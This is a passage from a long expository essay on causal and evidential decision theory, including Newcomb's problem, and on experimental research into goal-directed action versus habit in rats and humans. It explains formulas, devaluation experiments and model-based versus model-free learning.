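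But variables let us reuse what we have learned. A doctor who knows how LDL and HDL each affect risk can evaluate a new drug knowing only that it adds 10 to HDL and has no other important effects. The drug should lower the risk by 1 point. Someone who thinks about each act as a separate scenario would need a new source of knowledge for each new drug.

A critic could drop even the list of acts and imagine the whole universe in a different state, with the laws of physics determining the rest. Pearl doubts that this leaves room for causes. If the model includes everything, he writes, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside the model to intervene on it. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger sees no difficulty in imagining a different total state and calculating what follows. He may well be right about the calculation, but no agent could carry it out,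 and questions about acts never specify a total state. They mention only a drug, for example, or a train. Eagle points out that if we fix only what happens in one small region, the laws don't determine what happens in any other, because the surroundings could overwhelm it. To get an answer, we have to assume something about the surroundings, such as that they stay as they are or vary in the usual way. In doing so we separate what the act changes from what it leaves alone, even if we never call either of them a variable.

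## Whether rational choice needs causal counterfactuals: decision theory from 1969

Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should ask how probable each outcome is given that it does the act, using ordinary conditional probability. They deny that the agent must also distinguish what its act would change from what it would not affect. If they are right, the third premise of the argument is false. Causal decision theorists reply that an agent who follows this advice will sometimes knowingly take the worse option.

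The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Both sides reject this reasoning. Studying makes passing more likely, so the probabilities she uses must depend on whether she studies. The two sides disagree about what kind of dependence this is.

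### Two formulas and two boxes

Richard Jeffrey set out the evidential theory in 1965. An act A has the evidential value

EV(A) = Σ P(O | A) · V(O), summed over all outcomes O,

where V(O) is how much the agent values O. J. Dmitri Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* reduces this to a slogan: prefer the act you would be most glad to learn you had performed. Jeffrey saw no difference between preferring something as news and preferring it as an act, because "you make the news".

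In the simplest causal formula, the probability of a counterfactual replaces the conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) · V(O),

where A □→ O stands for "if I did A, O would happen".

The formulas usually rank acts in the same order. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a case where they do not, which he named after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or take both. Yesterday a predictor forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would leave the transparent one. Whichever choice she makes, she is 99% confident that the forecast was right.

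| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out the evidential values:

EV(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

EV(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. With these sums, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is barely better than chance.

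The causal calculation starts from the agent's probability p that the million is already in the box. Her choice cannot change what is there, so p is the same for both acts. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. The student's argument had the same form, but it failed because studying affects whether she passes. Kment also gives a supporting argument from Nozick. If the agent could look into the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw. She knows this, so it seems she should take both without looking.

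People who take one box do get richer, and evidentialists consider this the best argument for taking one box. Causal decision theorists answer that the game rewards irrationality. The average winnings compare people who mostly faced a full box with people who mostly faced an empty one, much as the clinic's records compared young patients with old ones. The encyclopedia describes a compromise in which it is rational, before any forecast is made, to develop a disposition to take one box, but still irrational to take one box when the time comes. Functional decision theory, a later proposal, rejects this compromise and holds that taking one box is itself rational.

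The same problem arises without a mysterious predictor. Two prisoners who know they think exactly alike must each decide in isolation whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. But one prisoner's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, so evidential values favour cooperation even though neither can influence the other.

### What stays fixed when one supposes an act

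Gibbard and Harper (1978) published the causal formula in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. Robert Stalnaker had proposed it in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. Gibbard and Harper start from the claim that when a person weighs a major decision, it is rational to ask of each act what would happen if she performed it, which is nearly the second premise.

The answer depends on how she reads the "if". She might think, "If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there." In this *backtracking* counterfactual, she reasons from the act back to its causes and then forward to their other effects. If the formula allowed backtracking, the causal value of one box would also be $990,000 and the two theories would agree. They therefore disagree in Newcomb's problem only because the formula excludes such reasoning. On a non-backtracking reading, as in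 Lewis's closest worlds, the past stays almost entirely as it was.

Lewis (1979) defended this as the standard reading of counterfactuals, though not the only one. In some contexts it is right to say that if Caesar had commanded in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, and in others that he would have used catapults. But the fact that a reading is standard in ordinary speech doesn't show that an agent should use it when making a choice.

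*Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (Stern 2016) gives a practical reason to keep the circumstances fixed when asking what another choice would have led to. The football coach Pete Carroll lost a Super Bowl after calling a pass that the other team intercepted. Watching the tape, he could ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run instead. But to call better plays, he needs to know what a run would have led to in the circumstances he was in. Keeping those circumstances fixed gives him an answer he can apply whenever similar ones recur. He asks about a past play to get a prospective counterfactual for the next game. An evidentialist could accept all this, because nothing on the field had been a sign of what Carroll would call.

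The simple formula fails when outcomes depend on chance. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. The claims that you would lose $99 if you took the bet and that you would lose $100 if you took it may both be untrue. If so, both counterfactuals have probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero and looks no worse than refusing.

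Lewis, in *Causal decision theory*, an article first published in 1981, avoids this by using *dependency hypotheses*. Each such hypothesis K is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does now, and it can include chances. The formula becomes

EU(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K), summed over all dependency hypotheses K.

The coin bet involves one hypothesis, that taking it would give an even chance of each loss, so the bet is worth −$99.50. Newcomb's problem involves two, that the box is full and that it is empty, and taking both boxes is $1,000 better under each. Lewis accused noncausal theorists of "managing the news", which means arranging to get good news about matters they do not control.

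Brian Skyrms tried to do without counterfactuals by listing the factors outside the agent's influence, but Gallow notes that Skyrms also accepted a counterfactual version of his theory. Gallow finds that all the founders of causal decision theory relied on counterfactuals and differed mainly over how to interpret them and how much they settle. So if the causal theorists are right, rational agents need a prospective counterfactual for every option, which is a demanding form of the argument's second premise.

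Arif Ahmed used bets on determinism to show a problem with keeping the past fixed. Let D be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws of nature, makes it certain that you will not raise your arm now. If you raise it, you win $10 if D is true and lose $1 if it is false. If you keep it down, you win $1 if D is true and lose $10 if it is false. You cannot influence D, and raising your arm is $9 better whether D is true or false, so the causal formula favours raising it. But if you are certain of determinism, you know that you will lose $1 if you raise your arm and win $1 if you keep it down.

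Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep your arm down. In his hybrid theory, you evaluate an option evidentially on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your act, and causally on the assumption that they don't. You then average the two results, weighted by how probable you think each assumption is. Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory against this kind of case. Few real decisions involve a bet about determinism, but the example undermines the claim that a rational agent must always hold fixed whatever it cannot influence.

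Wolfgang Schwarz, who accepts causal decision theory, raises a more ordinary worry in a 2019 blog post, *Why would you do that?* A man who is afraid of heights decides to stay away from a cliff edge. To evaluate going there, he must suppose that he went. If he also supposes a motive that made sense of going, he imagines himself unafraid, and the walk looks pleasant. If he keeps his actual motives fixed, he imagines that some glitch in his brain made him walk to the edge, which would alarm him and send him to a doctor. Neither supposition tells him what he wants to know. A commenter suggested stipulating that people act for reasons that last until the act is complete. Schwarz replied that a man who walks to the edge with no reason at all would still wonder why he was doing it.

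### Knowing one's own motives

Motives also matter to the evidentialists' main defence, the *tickle defence*, because the troublesome correlation may disappear for an agent who knows her own motives. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) discusses the standard example, in which smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that the gene would have to work through something the agent can notice, such as a craving for a cigarette.

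In an invented population of 1,000 people, 200 carry the gene. Cancer develops in 50% of carriers and 5% of the others, whether or not they smoke. The craving affects 160 of the carriers and 80 of the others. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, as does one in ten without it. Overall, about 28% of smokers get cancer but only 8% of non-smokers, and someone who used these percentages would give up a harmless pleasure. But a person who notices that she has the craving knows that she belongs to a group in which 35% get cancer, whether or not they smoke. The craving *screens off* smoking from cancer, meaning that once she knows she has the craving, smoking is no further evidence of cancer. If she enjoys smoking, an evidentialist will now tell her to smoke, as a causal theorist would.

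The defence works only if the gene affects smoking solely through the craving. Suppose the gene also weakens resolve, unnoticed, so that 152 of the 160 carriers with the craving smoke, but only 64 of the 80 non-carriers with it. There are still 216 smokers with the craving, but about 37% of them get cancer, compared with 20% of those who resist. Resisting is therefore again evidence of a lower cancer risk, and an evidentialist will advise against smoking, although smoking is still harmless.

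One could answer that a fully self-aware agent would also notice her weak resolve. But if she knows everything that determines her choice, she can work out what she will do, and the other option then has probability zero. P(O | A) is undefined for that option, because it is usually defined as the probability of O and A together divided by the probability of A. So the tickle defence needs an agent who knows enough about her motives to remove the correlation, but not enough to be certain what she will choose.

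Jeffrey proposed that an agent should take her own decision into account when she evaluates her options. In Newcomb's problem, if she has decided on one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so carrying out the decision is worth $990,000 and switching to both is worth $991,000. If she has decided on both, carrying that out is worth $11,000 and switching to one box is worth $10,000. She would be content to carry out only the decision to take both, which again agrees with causal theory. But this assumes that the predictor forecast her decision and not her act. If the predictor also anticipates last-minute changes of mind, the act remains evidence about the box even after she has decided.

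Vassend points out that the evidentialist is in effect conditioning on confounders, as a causal theorist would. This suggests that she is relying on causal knowledge without acknowledging it. If smoking caused cancer through tar, a smoker who held fixed the tar in her lungs would be making a mistake, and she would need causal knowledge to see that she should hold her craving fixed instead. The evidentialist can answer that a smoker conditions on whatever she knows when she chooses, and she knows about her craving but not about the tar that tonight's cigarettes will leave. She therefore doesn't have to sort the variables into causes and effects.

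The barometer case is harder for the evidentialist. She can refuse to push the needle up to avert a storm, reasoning that a needle she pushes by hand is no sign of the weather. But if nobody has ever pushed one, she seems to need the causal diagram to justify that reasoning. Vassend argues that if evidentialists may justify their probabilities in any way they like, the difference between evidential and causal decision theory disappears.

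Vassend also describes cases unrelated to Newcomb's problem in which the best act has no influence on the desired outcome. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovering untreated, and the only two treatments would each reduce it to 50%. Intuitively, doing nothing makes no difference and the treatments do harm. In evidential terms, though, the overall probability of recovery is an average of 90% and 50%, weighted by how likely the patient is to choose each option, so it is below 90% unless the patient is certain to do nothing. Doing nothing therefore counts as raising the probability of recovery, and an act that leaves the probability unchanged can never be better than every alternative. The evidentialist still makes the right choice, but Vassend objects that she makes it for the wrong reason. That objection matters for a claim about how agents reason, but not for one about how well they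 choose.

### The act as an intervention

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that the two theories disagree more about what kind of event an act is than about how to choose. Christopher Hitchcock and Stern later developed the approach, which represents the agent's situation with a causal diagram and computes P(O | do(A)) by removing the arrows into A.

We can illustrate their point by adding a switch to the smoking diagram. Craving and resolve determine whether a person smokes unless the switch is on, in which case the switch alone determines it. Stern explains that the switch must be independent of the other causes of smoking, including the gene. We can then use ordinary conditional probabilities throughout. In the original example, a person who smokes with the switch off has about a 28% risk of cancer. If the switch is on, her risk is 14%, the rate in the whole population,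 whether the switch makes her smoke or abstain.

On this account, an agent who regards her act as another event like those in the records will use the 28%, while one who regards it as an intervention will use the 14%. Both can use conditional probabilities to maximise expected utility. Part of the old dispute then becomes a factual question about whether the cause of the act is also connected to the outcome by another route. A smoker has good reason to set the records aside if her doctor tosses a coin to decide for her, but not if she merely gives in to a craving.

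But this does not settle Newcomb's problem. The agent knows that the forecast is 99% accurate for people like her, however freely they seem to choose. Something about her that led to her act must therefore have influenced the forecast too, and Woodward's conditions for an intervention exclude that. She can still calculate what an intervention would achieve, but a causal theorist who recommends both boxes on this basis is saying that she should evaluate her act as if it were an intervention, even though she has reason to believe it isn't. That is a principle about how to choose, and evidentialists can reject it without making a factual mistake.

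### Predicting one's own choice

An agent can treat her act in a causal diagram as a variable she sets or as one she predicts. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977, and Isaac Levi after him, argued that she should not do both while deliberating. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. As the thesis is usually stated, a traveller choosing between two trains cannot meaningfully believe, while she is choosing, that she is 70% likely to take the early one.

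Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, complains that critics overstate the thesis he shares with Spohn, which is that unconditional probabilities for one's own options have no use in deliberation. Neither holds that such probabilities are contradictory in themselves, which would take further assumptions.

A bet shows why the traveller's 70% might be odd. Ramsey measured a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would bet. If the traveller were offered a ticket that pays $1 for taking the early train, she could make it pay by taking that train, so the price she would accept would reveal what she is willing to do for a dollar, not how likely she thinks the journey is. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2018) argue that the thesis is correct if degrees of belief are betting odds in Ramsey's sense, but that a trivial extension of his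 model makes it false. They think much of the disagreement is about how people use words such as "belief", "intention" and "prediction".

Ahmed, James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz consider the case for the thesis weak or the thesis clearly false. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes a sustained attack by Alan Hájek, who argues that the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. He worries, among other things, that it would leave a rational person unable to assign any probability to some propositions. This seems to be a direct problem for the evidential formula, since the usual definition of P(O | A) divides by the probability of A. An evidentialist who accepts Levi's view would have to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead.

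Liu and Price reply to Hájek in *Heart of DARCness* (2019) by pointing out that any system that takes time to update its beliefs has gaps in them while it is updating. They propose that deliberation may be such an update. If so, the gap is harmless, and a model that cannot represent it is at fault.

The thesis is more plausible if it covers only the choice at hand. A professor who knows that he never finishes reviews should decline to write one, because he can predict that he won't finish it later. So even someone who accepts Levi's view needs a model in which she predicts some of her own acts. If Levi is right, the act she is now choosing differs from those acts because she decides it rather than predicts it. This supports the part of the third premise that requires a variable the agent treats as settable, but it doesn't show that the links from that variable to outcomes have to be causal.

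### What both sides need

Neither formula can recommend anything without a list of options, and Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, shows that specifying this list is not trivial. A walker at a junction can turn left or right. If the list also includes rising into the sky, that option may have the highest expected utility, and the theory will recommend something she cannot do.

How each option is described also matters. Suppose a walker finds a bush whose berries are blueberries but, as far as she knows, are probably poisonous. She is able to "eat a blueberry", but the probability of poisoning given that she eats a blueberry is about zero, so either formula could favor eating. She has to evaluate the option as "eat a berry from this bush" instead, because that description includes only what she knows.

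Schwarz himself uses causal and counterfactual terms to define what an agent can do. An act is available if some decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if the agent would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. This is a theorist's description of the agent from outside, though. The walker needs to represent the two paths, but she doesn't need to represent how her desires produce her decisions.

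Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* treats evidential and causal theories as variants of one scheme. In both, the agent supposes that she performs each act in turn, assigns probabilities to outcomes under that supposition, and weights the outcomes by those probabilities. Since she will perform only one of the acts, evidentialists too must consider which outcomes accompany acts that never happen. They can therefore accept the first premise and a weak form of the second, in which "what would follow" from an act means only what is probable given that act. They reject the third premise, that the supposition must work like an intervention in a causal model.

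If an agent's only evidence comes from acts unconnected with anything else that affects the outcome, such as pressing a lever at random moments, the two kinds of supposition give the same probabilities. An experimenter could not tell from the agent's choices which kind it uses, or whether it supposes anything at all. To tell the two kinds apart, the experimenter would have to let the agent observe a correlation it did not help produce, and then give it the chance to act.

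## Goal-directed action and habit, from 1981

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food seems to press because it expects food. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike explained such behaviour without any expectation. He held that a reward strengthens the connection between what an animal senses and what it has just done, so the sight of the lever comes to trigger a press. On this account, the rat does not learn that pressing leads to food. Edward Tolman later held that animals do learn what their acts lead to. Both accounts predict that the rat will press, so watching it earn more pellets could not show which was right. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain how the predictions differ. If Tolman was right, the rat should press less once it no longer wants the food, or once pressing no longer produces it.

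Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call behaviour *goal-directed* if it depends on a belief that an act causes an outcome and on a desire for that outcome. These criteria concern how an animal produces an act, so they bear on whether it uses a model to choose. Any stored record that connects the act to the outcome counts as a belief, whether or not it resembles a sentence, provided that a change in what the animal wants can alter its behaviour through that record.

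### Taking away the desire

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and gave them the other kind free. They then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two foods, until the rats refused it. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. The researchers then returned the lever but delivered no pellets, which is called testing in extinction. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

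Both groups had been ill, so illness alone cannot explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The experimenters had to withhold the pellets during the test, because otherwise the rats could have learned to stop by getting a nasty pellet each time they pressed. Since the rats had never had that experience, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting. So the result is evidence that rats can use a prospective counterfactual, at least about a single familiar act.

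The "desire" in the definition is less simple than it looks. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two acts in sequence, first for water and then, in a single session, for sugar water. Half the rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. During the sugar session, the rats performed the first act 5 or 6 times a minute and the second 6 or 7 times. Immediately afterward, eight rats received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to devalue the sugar water. The next day, in a test without rewards, the rats injected immediately performed the second act less than the others did, but the two groups did not differ on the first act.

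In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the session, and half then tasted the sugar water again. That half performed the first act less than the rats that tasted only water. It seems that a rat may have to taste something and find that it no longer likes it before the change affects acts some way removed from the reward. Hunger works similarly. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing in extinction unless they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry. So a rat may know what its act leads to and still judge the outcome by an out-of-date value.

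### Taking away the connection

The other test, called *contingency degradation*, leaves the desire intact but changes what the act achieves. In 1980 Hammond gave rats a fixed chance of a reward for the first press in each second, and then added a chance of a free reward at the end of every second without a press. When the two chances were equal, the rats largely stopped pressing. Perez and Dickinson point out, however, that the rats now received far more rewards and may have been too busy consuming them to press.

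Balleine and Dickinson dealt with this in 1998 by varying the kind of food. Each press had a 5% chance of producing food, and later each second without a press had the same chance. A rat that pressed once a second would then receive three portions a minute on average, and so would a rat that never pressed. The free food was the same as the earned food for one group and different for the other, and the group given different food pressed more.

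In the first group, pressing no longer raised the probability of food, so by Menzies and Price's definition it no longer caused food. In the second group, pressing still determined which food arrived. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence than Hammond's result. A learner that kept one score for pressing and another for waiting would also give up pressing once both were equally rewarded, especially if pressing took effort. But if it liked the two foods equally, it would behave the same way in both groups. The rats' behaviour suggests they kept track of which food followed which act.

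### When rats keep pressing

In 1982 Adams reported that devaluation stops affecting rats' behaviour after enough training. An overtrained rat keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. Psychologists call this a *habit*, meaning behaviour that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that a habit forms when an animal no longer experiences a correlation between how often it responds and how much reward it gets, so repetition may not be what produces habits. Two ways of rewarding presses illustrate the idea. On a *ratio schedule*, each press has a fixed chance of reward. If that chance is 1 in 20, a rat that goes from 20 presses a minute to 40 raises its average reward from one pellet a minute to two. On an *interval schedule*, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. If the wait is about a minute,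 the rat gets roughly one pellet a minute at either speed.

In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues trained pairs of rats on the ratio and interval schedules, matching the chance of reward per press within each pair. Devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones. Matching rewards per minute instead gave the same result. Pressing still caused food for the interval-trained rats, since a rat that never pressed would get none. The rats seem to have learned less about whether food depended on pressing than about whether more pressing brought more food.

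Perez and Dickinson turned this into a model. Their simulated agent divides the last few minutes into 20-second samples and computes the correlation between the number of presses and the number of rewards in each. This correlation determines the strength of goal-directed control, g, while a separate habit strength, h, grows with reward. The tendency to press depends on

I × g + h,

where I is 1 if the agent wants the outcome and 0 if it does not. Devaluation therefore removes the goal-directed part and leaves the habit. With practice, the agent's pressing becomes steadier, leaving less variation to correlate with reward, and g falls. In effect, an agent that always does the same thing stops getting evidence about what its act changes.

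This model requires much less than a causal diagram. The agent stores only a number for how its own act varies with an outcome, which would make it an egocentric agent in Woodward's sense. Neither test shows whether a rat distinguishes doing something from seeing it happen. Other researchers began to test that in 2006.

The model also accounts for some exceptions to the overtraining effect. On fixed-interval schedules, rats pause after each reward and speed up as the next one approaches, so their pressing rate keeps varying, and they remain sensitive to devaluation. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats stayed goal-directed after long training on several ratio schedules, and even seemed to become more so.

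Having a choice also affects sensitivity to devaluation. Kosaki and Dickinson trained rats on interval schedules with two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation even when only one lever was present at the test. Rats trained with one lever and given the other food free did not. So the rats trained with two levers kept track of what each lever produced, as we would expect from the second premise, while the rats with one lever kept earning food without doing so.

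### A stored score and a search

Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents can learn from rewards, has a similar distinction. Daw, Niv and Dayan applied it to these experiments in 2005, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. A *model-free* learner keeps a running score for each act in each situation, a single number that estimates how much reward will eventually follow. A *model-based* learner stores what each act leads to next. For the rat, pressing puts food in a tray, and going to the tray gets the food. To evaluate an act, the model-based learner works through such steps to the outcomes and adds up their values.

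Suppose that pressing a lever has a learned value of 10, and that the food then becomes worthless. A model-based learner that knows this multiplies the probability that pressing brings food by the food's present value. The result used to be 1 × 10 and is now 1 × 0, so it stops at once, without pressing again. A model-free learner has only the stored 10. After each press it adjusts this value, V, towards the reward r that it has just received:

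new V = V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1 and r is 0, each press removes a tenth of the remaining value. V falls from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90 and 5.31 over the first six presses. Only at the seventh does it fall below half its old value, to 4.78.

A second model-free learner, whose food was still good, would show the same decline in an extinction test, because it would also receive no food. The evidence for goal-directed behaviour therefore comes from the difference between groups, which model-free learners of this kind would not show, and not from a gradual decline.

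Before the food lost its value, both kinds of learner pressed the lever and got what they wanted, so an agent in a stable setting can reach a goal without representing consequences. Model-free learning also takes less time and computation at the moment of choice, because the agent looks up a stored value instead of searching a model (Kool, 2018). The success of model-free learners refutes the second premise if "comparing options" covers any process that reliably picks the better act. The premise may still hold for agents that must adjust to a new outcome value before trying the act again. The proofs of 2025 and 2026 concern agents that can achieve many goals, which is more demanding than pressing one lever.

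When the contingency changes, a model-based learner may have no such head start. If someone disconnects the lever while the food is still good, the model-based learner also has to find out that pressing no longer works. If it lowers its estimate of the probability that pressing delivers food by a tenth after each failure, the value of pressing falls at the same rate as in the model-free learner. Unlike the model-free learner, though, it can use information from elsewhere. If it finds the tray blocked, for instance, it can lower the value of pressing without pressing again.

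Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain has both systems and relies on whichever is less uncertain. Early in training, the model makes better use of limited experience. Later the stored values become reliable, while searching the model still introduces errors at each step. If so, habits should take over with practice, and more readily for a lever press than for the final approach to the food, which requires less search. With two acts and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, so the model keeps its advantage.

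Lesion studies support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. The theory explains the overall pattern of these results, but Daw and colleagues did not try to fit exact response rates.

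### Two steps in people

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to distinguish the two kinds of learning in people without devaluing anything. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes how it works. A person first chooses left or right, which leads to one of two screens, say green or yellow. There she makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift over time, so she has to keep learning. In the original version, each first choice led to its usual screen 70% of the time and to the other 30%.

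Suppose left leads to green 70% of the time and to yellow otherwise, and right does the reverse. A learner starts by valuing left, right, green and yellow at 0.5 each. It chooses left, lands on yellow, and wins a reward worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, a model-free learner raises the value of left to 0.6 and is more likely to choose left again. A model-based learner instead raises the value of yellow to 0.6. Left is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so this learner switches to right.

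People's choices showed both patterns. Brain scans showed that a signal in the ventral striatum, another deep brain region, reflected both kinds of prediction, in proportions matching the person's choices. This was less expected than the behavior, because many researchers had thought the signal reflected only model-free prediction errors, the r − V in the formula above. The result counts against a separate model-free system in that region. Later studies have also found mixtures. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, the average weight on model-based choice was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is entirely model-based.

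These weights do not measure how well people can plan. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original task gave people little incentive to be model-based. The task also does not always show that people can build a model for themselves. In the version described in *How Accumulated Real Life Stress Experience and Cognitive Speed Interact on Decision-Making*, the instructions explained the task's structure in detail, and participants had 50 practice trials. Choices can also look model-free because someone who has learned two presses as a single sequence may repeat the whole sequence after a reward, even if she originally chose it by planning.

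### People who stay flexible

Until 2018 only one experiment, with 31 participants, had shown that overtraining produces habits in people (Tricomi and colleagues, 2009). *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) then reported five attempts to produce the effect, two of them close replications of Tricomi's experiment. In the last column of the table, a value of 4 means that the results are four times as probable if training has no effect on sensitivity to devaluation as if it has one. Values below 1 favour an effect.

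| Task | People | Training compared | Evidence against an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
| Press keys for sweets and corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| Press keys for sweets and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

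In the shock experiment, de Wit and colleagues disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Participants then made 74% fewer responses to the cue for that wrist, but only 2% fewer to the other cue. In the experiment with sweets and corn chips, participants ate one of the foods until they wanted no more of it. Those with one day of training then pressed 0.24 times a second less for that food than they had in training, and 0.42 times a second more for the other. For those with three days, the decrease was 0.40 and the increase was 0.44. Longer training did not make participants less sensitive to what they wanted.

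These failures don't show that people lack habits. Participants in all five experiments still made some responses for devalued outcomes. In the replications, experimenters also reminded people each day that they could stop pressing, and tested them outside the noisy scanner that Tricomi had used. Three days may be too short to form a new habit, since people in one diary study took an average of 66 days. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

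More recent experiments have had some success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a mobile game and found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But more engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more training and rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports producing inflexible responses in about an hour. Its method excluded about half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and nobody has yet checked it against other tests of habit.

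It is also doubtful that habits are model-free learning. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on a model in the two-step task responded more to devaluation, as the theory predicts. But model-free learning was unrelated to this response in both studies. In the app experiment, an exploratory analysis linked model-free learning to *goal-directed* behaviour and found no link for model-based learning. None of these results supports treating a person's model-free score as a measure of habit. In any case, a failure to respond to devaluation could come from either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

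Some behaviour is neither goal-directed nor habitual. If people have learned to press one key for popcorn and another for sweets, a picture associated with popcorn makes them favour the popcorn key, even after they have lost their appetite for popcorn. The picture seems to bring popcorn to mind, and that thought prompts the response without the person evaluating the outcome. So representing a consequence is not enough to make an act goal-directed.

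Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, question the separation of belief from desire. They propose that an agent's goals determine which situations it distinguishes. A person walking to a park can treat all routes as equivalent until she also wants coffee, when she has to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't. If so, a devaluation test might change an animal's model as well as what it wants. The 1981 experiment poses a problem for a strong version of this view. While the rats were hungry and willing to eat both foods, they had little need to record which one the lever produced, yet their later behaviour shows that they had recorded it.

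## Experiments on seeing, doing and imagining, from 2006

According to the fourth premise, an agent that can work out the consequences of its own acts can also imagine, because it only has to apply the same operation to other variables. This could mean that choosing and imagining draw on the same *knowledge* of causes, that they use the same *mechanism*, or that they *develop* together, with children becoming capable of both at about the same age. One of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a driver looking for a hotel and a novelist planning a fictional murder can use the same map of Paris, but they do different things with it and may have learned to do them decades apart.

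All three claims assume that the knowledge is about causes. A rat that presses less for food it no longer wants must know what pressing leads to, but it may not distinguish a tone it produced from one it merely heard.

### Rats in the barometer problem

Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006), in *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, gave rats a version of the barometer problem. A light replaced atmospheric pressure, a tone replaced the needle, and sugar water replaced the storm. Over six days, each rat saw the light 48 times, followed 24 times by the tone and 24 times by sugar water. (Some rats heard clicks instead of seeing a light.) The tone and the sugar water never occurred together. Another 24 times, the rat heard a noise while sugar water was available. If rats interpret such sequences as causal, they should have learned that the light causes both the tone and the sugar water, and that the noise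 causes sugar water directly.

The researchers then added a lever to each cage. For some rats, each press produced ten seconds of the tone. Each of these rats had a partner in a neighbouring cage that heard the tone at the same time but whose lever did nothing. Neither rat received any food. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the feeder during the tone, as a measure of how strongly it expected food. All the rats had learned the same associations, so if they relied on those alone, they should have checked the feeder equally often. But a rat that regarded its press as the cause of the tone had no reason to infer that the light had been on and therefore to expect sugar water.

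The rats did look for food less often when they had produced the tone themselves. For the noise, it made no difference whether they had produced it. The causal account predicts this too, because a direct cause of food should bring food no matter what produces it.

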